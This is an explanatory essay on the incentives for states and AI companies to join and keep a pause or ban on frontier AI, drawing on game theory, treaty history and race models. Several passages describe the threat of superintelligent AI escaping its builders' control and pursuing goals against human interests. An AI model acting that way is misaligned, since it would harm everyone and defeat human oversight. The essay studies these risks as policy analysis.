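# Why states and companies would agree to pause or ban frontier AI development, and how that differs from enforcing it

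## Pauses, bans and pacing: what is asked, and of whom

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and lately some company leaders have proposed that the world stop or slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. These proposals raise two separate questions: whether the governments and companies that matter would want to join such an agreement and keep to it, given what they expect to happen otherwise, and whether anyone could impose it on those who refuse. States keep many agreements that no outside power could force on them, so it is a mistake to conclude, as people often do, that they wouldn't join or keep this one because nobody could impose it.

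### What would stop, and for how long

A pause is a temporary stop to advances in capability. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Most AI research and all products already on the market could continue. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested setting the limit at some amount of computation, because the computation used in a training run is a good proxy for the resulting model's power. Labs and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. Restarting would depend on the date, since the letter set a minimum length and gave nobody the power to extend it.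 The institute also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, didn't explain how anyone would verify it.

A ban has no end date. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field that matters. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build ASI safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The one-sentence Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, said this was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual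 sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That may be a fair account of the intent, but the prohibition would still work like a ban for a government or company that wants ASI, because it would last until other people were satisfied.

Bans also differ in how much they cover. The Statement covers superintelligence but not today's frontier models. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour a worldwide "Halt" to developing and deploying any frontier system until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe, which they think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled ASI to kill everyone.

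Pacing limits the speed of progress without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Since nothing stops, nobody has to authorise a restart, and the recurring decision is whether a company may take its next step. Amodei distinguishes pacing from stopping or pausing, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

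These categories overlap. A six-month pause that governments keep renewing becomes a ban, and a strict enough speed limit is hard to tell from a pause. Writers also use "moratorium" for both pauses and bans, so it helps to check whether a proposal has an end date.

### Whose consent matters

In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute described the targets of its letter as "a very small pool of actors". It is small because frontier training needs enormous amounts of specialised computing power, and a few actors control most of it.

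The US and Chinese governments are the first that would be asked to agree to a pause. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap is smaller in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which credits American organisations with 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones with 30 and South Korean ones with five. That list includes models notable for reasons other than capability, so computing power is probably the better guide to who could advance the frontier.

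Below the level of government, the main actors are a handful of companies. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba at the top. In September 2026, the White House sought a voluntary safety accord with American developers, and six company leaders signed it. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them: the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, OpenAI's president, and the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. The companies that own the hardware are a slightly different group. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among those five.

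The consent of countries that supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment also matters, even if they aren't expected to build superintelligence first, because a supplier can refuse to supply, or can undercut an agreement by supplying someone outside it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Smuggling weakens this leverage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power.

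### What is at stake

Barnett and Scher list the dangers that lead people to ask for restraint. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and people cannot stop them, perhaps ending in extinction. Another is misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon. Great powers might also go to war over AI, and a harmful regime might use it to make itself permanent. Restraint would also delay AI's benefits, which Barnett and Scher count as a drawback of the halt they want. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth.

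Estimates of these dangers and benefits vary enormously. The problem is strategic because the dangers and benefits are distributed differently. Loss of control would hurt everyone, including whoever built the system and countries that had held back, while much of the military and commercial gain from being first would go to the winner. Each side therefore bears only part of the risk it creates but could collect most of the gain.

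### Two games with the same risks

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a simple model, two countries, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain themselves or race for ASI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defends the simplification to two countries on the grounds that so few places have the necessary computing power and talent.

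A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player overall. Payoffs here depend on risk, and Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives illustrative estimates. In his example, a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds ASI while its rival does not, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. If both countries reason this way, each thinks it is the more careful builder and acts on its own estimate, though they cannot both be right.

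Carlsmith attaches no payoffs to these outcomes, so let extinction count as 0 and survival in a world led by one's own country as 100. Suppose, to begin with, that each country dreads its rival's leadership so much that a rival-led world also counts as 0, and that a world which neither dominates counts as 50. Racing alone is then worth 50% of 100, or 50. Mutual restraint is worth 90% of 50, or 45. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 25. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

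| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 45, 45 | 0, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 0 | 25, 25 |

A's best response is the choice that gives A the most, taking B's choice as fixed. If B restrains, A gets 45 by restraining and 50 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 25 by racing. Racing is A's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 25 each, although they would get 45 each if both restrained. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

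This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Trust doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. Both will hold back only if someone changes the payoffs, by penalizing racing or rewarding restraint.

In the next case, every extinction risk stays the same and only the countries' feelings about each other change. Each country values a world led by its rival at 40, since that is unwelcome but tolerable, and a world that neither dominates at 70.

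| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

If B races, A should still race, since it gets 33 rather than 16. But if B restrains itself, A does better to do the same, getting 63 rather than 50, because the better chance of leading the world is not worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Neither country has a dominant strategy any more, and the game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma.

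In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to restrain itself. With these numbers, A should restrain itself if it puts the chance that B will do so above about 57%. Inspections or credible promises that raise A's confidence past that point can be enough, without any penalty. Carlsmith stresses that the reverse also holds, because if each side announces that the other will obviously defect, both race and both feel vindicated.

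A small change in values can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With Carlsmith's risks, and with an undominated world valued halfway between a world the country leads and one its rival leads, this happens once the rival-led world is worth more than about 11 out of 100. Beliefs about danger can turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the second table's values stay the same but each country puts the risk from its own ASI at 20% and from its rival's at 30%, racing alone is worth 80, while mutual restraint is still worth 63. Carlsmith also raises a more hopeful possibility, that two simultaneous races are more dangerous than one. If mutual racing carried an 80% risk of extinction, it would be worth only 14, less than the 16 from standing aside, and restraint would be the dominant strategy.

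So people who disagree about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt largely disagree about how likely leaders think catastrophe is and how bad they think losing would be. Carlsmith adds that some players fit neither game. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary may race whatever others do, and may not want mutual restraint even if it could have it. Real governments also differ in strength, choose repeatedly and watch one another between choices, and a single-move table doesn't capture any of this.

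### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 Statement

The open letter of March 2023 gathered more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Russell, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and xAI founder Elon Musk. It asked labs to agree to pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. The Future of Life Institute in effect described a stag hunt. It believed that the labs would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

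No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. Amodei has since said that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it. Signing committed them to very little, since the statement did not call for anyone to stop anything.

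The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, called for a ban. *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported an unusually mixed group of supporters, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 134,000 people have now signed. In a poll that the institute released alongside the statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute was not a neutral pollster. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, though two of them are affiliated with the institute. Very few of the people who signed the statement or answered the poll could stop a training run themselves.

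The standard objection to a pause or ban is that a rival would continue development. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. President Trump expressed the thinking behind this objection in September 2026, in remarks that IANS reported: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The first argument does not support an open-ended ban, because it depends on the pause being short.

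The reply is a strong argument against stopping alone, because a country that stops while the other races gets its worst outcome in both tables, worth 0 in the first and 16 in the second. But since this is true in both tables, the reply cannot be used to tell which game the United States and China are in. Critics who say that a mutual ban would also fail must also claim that each country would race even if it were confident that the other had stopped, which is true only in the first table.

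## Joining an agreement, keeping it, and being forced to keep it

A government considering a pause has to decide whether to join and then, for as long as the pause lasts, whether to keep its promise. The participation constraint requires that joining be worth at least as much to the government as its outside option, which is what it expects if it refuses. For frontier AI, the outside option is usually a continued race. The compliance constraint requires that keeping the agreement be worth at least as much to a member as breaking it. An agreement can meet one constraint but not the other, and a change that fixes one may not help with the other.

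### A worked example

Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 1 if both race and 3 if both hold back. If one secretly races while the other holds back, the one that races gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Each country gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if they race, so both prefer the agreement and the participation constraint holds. But the compliance constraint fails, because once the agreement is in force, each country can get 4 instead of 3 by cheating while the other complies. Both would therefore join and then cheat, and each would end up with 1, as in a race.

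If inspectors catch a cheater with probability q, and a penalty then lowers the cheater's payoff by F, cheating is worth 4 − qF on average. Compliance is still worth 3, so the countries comply when qF is at least 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if the inspectors catch half of all cheaters, but it has to be 10 if they catch one in ten. Better detection can make up for weaker penalties, and stronger penalties for worse detection, but if either q or F is zero, the other has no effect.

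Next, suppose that one country is ahead in AI and expects 5 from an open race. Joining would give it only 3, so it refuses. Even perfect inspections and a ruinous penalty for cheating wouldn't change this, because joining would still give the leader only 3, and the penalty wouldn't apply to a country that never joined. To bring it in, someone has to make membership worth more or refusal worth less. The follower gains 2 from an agreement, so it could offer concessions worth up to 2. The leader needs all of that to match what it expects from racing, which would leave the follower no better off than before. If the leader expected only 4.5 from racing, the bargaining range would be concessions between 1.5 and 2, which would suit both. Alternatively, other countries could reduce what the leader expects from racing by at least 2, with or without its consent.

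People arguing about AI often don't separate these cases. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among American AI developers that no lab can afford to slow down alone. This view, like the objection that a rival would continue, is an argument against stopping alone. It applies equally to countries that would gladly join an agreement and to a leader that would refuse. Some recent work separates these questions. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspections of whole laboratories could enforce a slowdown, and separately that the United States and China might have reasons to want one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models both voluntary entry and the deterrence of breakout, a secret or sudden return to capability work.

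### What economists mean by incentive compatibility

People in the AI debate often say that an agreement must be "incentive-compatible". The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972 in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules work when people have private information and act in their own interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that rules are incentive-compatible in Hurwicz's sense if each participant does best by reporting private information truthfully, whatever the others do.

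*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) uses a version of incentive compatibility that covers actions as well as reports. In it, a trustworthy mediator hears everyone's private information and then recommends what each should do. The plan is incentive-compatible if nobody gains by lying or disobeying while everyone else is honest and obedient. The compliance constraint corresponds to obedience. Participation is a separate condition in this theory, and a plan can be incentive-compatible without meeting it.

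In Myerson's main example, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $20 or $100 to a possible buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Suppose a mediator asks for both values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. An owner who values the object at $0 then makes $30 on average by being honest, but $45 by claiming to value it at $80.

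Myerson's solution makes lying risky. When only one of the two reports being eager to trade, the mediator lets the sale go ahead five times in six, at a price equal to the reluctant party's value. The eager owner then makes about $33 on average whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie. The reluctant party breaks even, so it is still willing to take part. The drawback is that one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited the pair doesn't happen.

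Governments negotiating a pause would have a similar temptation. A government terrified of artificial superintelligence does better if it appears relaxed, because it will have to concede more if it plainly needs a deal. So two governments that both want an agreement could still fail to reach one.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also describes economists' work on sharing the cost of a public good. Economists have found rules that make honesty worthwhile and waste nothing, but these work only if participation is mandatory, because some people would be better off staying out. If a project instead needs everyone's voluntary agreement, the chance of funding it tends towards zero as the number of people grows. Nobody can make a treaty mandatory for a great power, so this is a problem for an agreement that needs a hundred willing governments, though much less so for one that mainly needs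 two.

In the AI debate, "incentive-compatible" usually has a looser meaning, which doesn't involve a mediator or truthful reports. An agreement is incentive-compatible in this sense if it meets both the participation and the compliance constraint for every actor it needs. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that one plan for a US–China slowdown confuses "a shared interest with an incentive-compatible bargain". Friedman asks who would keep the technological lead, who would inspect military-linked sites, and how the countries would divide the gains. Monitoring can reveal a violation, Friedman writes, but it can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. The looser meaning is more useful for discussing treaties, though the original theory's warning about bluffing still applies.

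### Keeping a promise without an outside authority

A self-enforcing agreement is one that its members keep because of their own interests and their responses to one another. Repetition can make the example self-enforcing. Suppose the countries play the same game round after round, and each responds to any cheating by racing from then on. A cheater gains 1 in the round when it cheats, getting 4 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3. Cheating leaves a country no better off if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. The threat to race is believable because a country that discovers cheating gets 1 by racing and 0 by continuing to hold back.

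Enforcement means using penalties or force to make an actor comply, whether or not it consented. Verification means checking whether the parties are doing what they promised. In the example, verification determines q and enforcement determines F. Self-enforcing agreements usually need verification too, because a country can't respond to cheating it doesn't know about.

Enforcement can also remove the opportunity to cheat. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts agreements that rely on sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council with proposals in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any member could then halt development by withholding its key. That would be much stronger than a fine, but each country would first have to let its rivals hold the keys, which makes it harder to get countries to join.

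Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, disputes the claim that an equilibrium enforces itself, because the claim leaves out illegal moves. A player with no better legal move may still gain from an illegal one, so the analysis has to cover both kinds, in what Hurwicz calls the "true game". For AI, a payoff table with only "restrain" and "race" may make an agreement look stable when secret training would wreck it.

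RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. In each period, a state can comply, race openly or cheat covertly. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheater shares the danger it creates, but it doesn't deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first. Stopping that state requires detection. RAND also finds that a state can't prove to a rival that it is complying if it can't see what its own AI industry is doing.

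*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable the less it adds to the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement that greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe is also more stable, because a defector gives up more safety.

### Why a long future makes terms harder to settle

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon put the problems of settling on an agreement and keeping it into one model. Two states choose between two deals, one favouring each state. Each holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in, and both are worse off while they have no deal. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they settled on.

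Whether states keep an agreement depends heavily on how much they value the future and how quickly they can detect cheating. With the payoffs in the example, Fearon's formula implies that states will comply if the annual discount rate times the number of years a rival takes to notice and respond to cheating is at most about 1.1. A state that discounts the future at 10% a year would comply even if detection and response took 11 years, but a state that discounts it at 50% a year would comply only if they took no more than about two years.

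Those figures are far too optimistic for AI. They depend on a cheater collecting a steady income, as it might from a hidden tariff, and on its victim always being able to retaliate later. A state that secretly built superintelligence might leave its rival unable to retaliate at all. Fearon describes the same problem in civil wars, where a faction that takes power can eliminate its opponents. RAND likewise finds that verification deters less as states come to believe that AGI is near, because little time remains to punish cheaters.

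Earlier theorists had concluded that a long future makes cooperation more likely. Fearon's main contribution was to show that it also makes states bargain harder. They benefit from the better deal for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for it, and a patient state loses little by conceding later. In one of Fearon's numerical cases, where the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and both states discount at 10% a year, they take a year on average to agree in the slowest equilibrium. With a discount rate of 2%, the same formula gives five years.

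Fearon finds some support for this in the early Cold War. American governments in the 1950s presented disarmament as a compliance problem, saying it was unenforceable because the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections. But President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, also believed that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American arms production indefinitely, and that waiting would bring better terms. Dulles wrote in 1955 that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. When the two sides did negotiate seriously, they chose subjects they could monitor, such as atmospheric nuclear tests and, once spy satellites arrived, missile numbers, and then argued mostly about terms.

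This evidence is only suggestive. Fearon could not measure well how much leaders valued the future, and he acknowledges that the theory gives no clear answer when many compromises are possible. Still, the argument implies that governments would haggle longer over an indefinite ban than over a six-month pause, because the terms of a ban could bind them for decades. The political scientist Dustin Tingley argues that a state that expects its bargaining position to weaken also has more reason to choose conflict now if it cares more about the future. A country that leads in AI and expects a pause to help its rival catch up would be in that position.

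### What a good compliance record shows

If Fearon is right, states rarely negotiate seriously over deals they expect others to break, so the negotiations that scholars study will make cheating look like a smaller problem than it is. A similar bias affects the treaties states sign. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars found that states usually comply with their treaties and that punishment explains little of this compliance. They attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation and assistance.

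Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the finding but reject the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than those elsewhere, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music. States may likewise comply with nearly every agreement they sign because they choose agreements that are easy to keep.

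They call the missing variable depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with 100% tariffs. Two periods of punishment are enough to hold them to a 5% cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

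Their examples fit this pattern fairly well. The first agreement from the US–Soviet arms talks of the 1970s froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, and the second allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. As trade rules and European integration deepened, governments also gave the World Trade Organization and the European Court of Justice more power against violators.

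The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War seem to contradict the claim that deep cooperation needs enforcement, because they brought deep cuts with little provision for it. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. That is plausible, but it sets aside the best counterexamples. Fearon objects that if fear of cheating had kept the superpowers from much better deals, their leaders should have been frustrated and looking for ways to improve enforcement, and Downs and colleagues don't show that they were.

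To interpret compliance with an AI agreement, we first need to know what the agreement requires. The White House accord of September 2026 requires very little. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, President Trump called it "morally binding", and critics pointed out that companies can define safety for themselves and that the text specifies no consequences for a breach. Even perfect compliance with the accord would be almost no evidence that governments and companies would comply with a pause. A pause would require a very large change from any government or company that intends to race. It would require a much smaller change from one that had become frightened enough to slow down anyway, so a government's beliefs about the danger affect how much enforcement it would need.

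### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union joined and broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 member states in *Biological Weapons Convention*. Yet the treaty has no formal system for verifying compliance, as the nonprofit NTI points out. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

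Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, gives the sequence of events. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, before there was any treaty. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, then proposed a ban. The Soviet Union opposed the ban until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Their version dropped Britain's provisions for on-site verification. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities and enough reserve capacity to begin producing thousands of tons of agents within a year. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest any nation has undertaken.

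The Soviet Union's participation constraint was easy to meet because membership brought no inspections and its main rival, the United States, had already disarmed. The Soviet compliance constraint failed because both q and F were close to zero. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was deep for the Soviet Union but shallow for the United States, which had already decided to do almost everything the treaty required.

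A different explanation is that the Soviet Union would have complied if it had trusted the United States to do so, which would make the case a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This explanation has some basis, because after November 1969 American agencies used a double agent to spread the false story that the US programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. The available Central Committee documents do not mention any such effect, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

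Discovery did not fix the problem quickly. The director of a major Soviet facility defected in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. President Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it existed. Russia admitted to it in 1992 and agreed to allow visits to its military facilities, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. In 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

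If the Convention had included inspections, the Soviet Union might not have joined. It had refused on-site inspections for years, and its leader Nikita Khrushchev once told an American envoy that inspectors would no more resist spying than a mouse would resist cheese. Inspections that satisfy the compliance constraint can violate the participation constraint, because a government that might lose secrets to inspectors has less reason to join.

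### Whether enforcement is just another incentive

The main objection to separating incentives from enforcement is that penalties are incentives. In the example, qF lowers the value of cheating just as a reward of the same size would raise the value of compliance. Hurwicz defines successful enforcement as making illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. Sanctions on a country that refuses to join lower the value of its outside option, and a large enough threat could satisfy anyone's participation constraint. On this view, any agreement becomes incentive-compatible once the penalties are big enough, so incentives and enforcement are not separate questions.

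The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that someone is willing to set up the penalties and pay for them. Suppose that punishing a violation would cost a government 2 in lost trade and bring it benefits worth only 1. The government won't punish the violation, and the cheater can work this out, so F is effectively zero whatever the treaty provides. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise similarly observe that a single violation often isn't worth the cost of retaliation. Enforcers therefore face participation and compliance constraints too.

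Hurwicz thinks that enforcers can be kept honest without an endless chain of further enforcers. Some officials believe in the rules, voters can remove corrupt supervisors, and ambitious officials can advance their careers by exposing wrongdoing. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with the first guard watching the last. Most of these solutions depend on institutions inside a country. Great powers have no shared electorate or higher court above them, which leaves something like the circle, in which members watch and punish each other.

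The United States and China are so far ahead in AI that each would be the only country able to impose a serious penalty on the other, and the most credible penalty would be to resume racing. A pause between them would therefore have to be largely self-enforcing. But the two powers could jointly penalize a smaller country that had never consented. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the companion site to the pro-ban book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly separates agreement from enforcement. It treats whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger as an open question, and calls for monitoring and enforcement against states that might go ahead regardless. But Washington and Beijing would enforce a ban on others only as long as they thought it worth the burden of sanctions or, in the extreme, military strikes.

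## When restraint serves a state better than racing

Many opponents of a pause agree that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but they argue that a self-interested state must race anyway because racing is its best choice whatever its rivals do. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, goes further and calls pausing "robustly dominated" however dangerous a state thinks superintelligence is. That is true only if winning is decisive, the winner keeps control of its AI, the rival is unwilling to stop, and outsiders cannot see whether a state is holding back. Each premise is open to doubt, and the one about keeping control of the AI matters most.

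### Is winning decisive?

The essay's author expects a capability threshold beyond which the leader's advantage reinforces itself and everyone else has to give in. The author concludes that no pause could last, because whoever crossed the threshold would no longer fear retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects similar predictions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a military advantage that is decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs.

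These predictions may be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Fearon's argument that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in military capability. If capability improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or see what was coming and intervene.

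A pause may still be possible even if winning the race would be decisive. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depends on the threat of later retaliation, which a decisive win would remove, but in a stag hunt each country does better to match the other's restraint even in a single round. Which game the countries face depends largely on the risk of losing control of AI.

### Does the winner keep control?

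Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make winning a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) attractive also make racing dangerous. For ASI to defeat every rival military, its abilities would have to grow extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's forces could also overwhelm the country that built it. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the data centres first. Even a controlled ASI would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens.

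The LessWrong essay instead relies on minimax regret, a rule that picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between a choice's result and the best result the state could have had. The author reasons that nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a rival is secretly cheating. The author concludes that a state should cheat under this rule, because pausing could leave it permanently subordinate, while cheating risks at worst sanctions or military strikes if others catch it.

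This leaves out the regret of building an ASI that escapes control when the rival was holding back. Suppose, as in the earlier stag hunt, that a country values a world it leads at 100, one that nobody dominates at 70, a rival-led world at 40 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that nobody knows whether ASI can be controlled, but that either both countries can control it or neither can. The worst regret from pausing is then 60, when the rival wins a race the country could have won. The worst regret from racing is 70, when the rival was holding back and the country's own ASI kills everyone, so pausing is now the choice that minimizes the worst regret.

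With these payoffs, racing is again the better choice if the rival might lose control of an ASI in circumstances where the country itself would have kept it, because the country could then lose the full 100 by pausing. The answer therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the technology or from the other side's carelessness. When a commenter raised the possibility that the winner loses control, the author agreed that winning would then be "a lottery rather than a clear reward", but replied that a state still couldn't tell whether its rival was using its computers for safety research or for cheating. That is a serious problem for verification, but it doesn't make racing the better choice regardless of what the rival does.

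### How bad losing control has to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first model of how a race to superhuman AI erodes safety. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Suppose there are two teams, each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, capability varies over as wide a range as safety, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. In equilibrium, the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%, but with two teams that think the other's victory would be only half as bad as a disaster, it is zero. Letting the original two teams see each other's capabilities raises their risk to 67%.

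Armstrong and colleagues set a safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, with a rival's victory somewhere from 0 to 1. For the most hostile teams, losing is therefore exactly as bad as a disaster, and the model has no room for a catastrophe far worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit. Their two countries each choose once between racing and pausing, and four quantities affect the result:

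- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start in computing power, research and other resources. It is zero for equal rivals.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, so the loser gets nothing if W = 1.
- The cost of lost control, C, has no upper limit. Each country gets −C if the winner's ASI escapes control, whoever built it.
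- Uncertainty, σ, determines how much the result depends on luck and how much on capability.

A country's safety level, s, is the chance that it keeps control if it wins. Pausing gives s = 1. Racing gives s = 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If a country wins with probability p and its rival's safety level is r, its expected payoff is:

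p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The first bracket is what the country expects if it wins, and the second is what it expects if its rival wins. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a country that pauses effectively adds 0.15, the safety given up, to the racer's capability. If the rivals are equal and σ is 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

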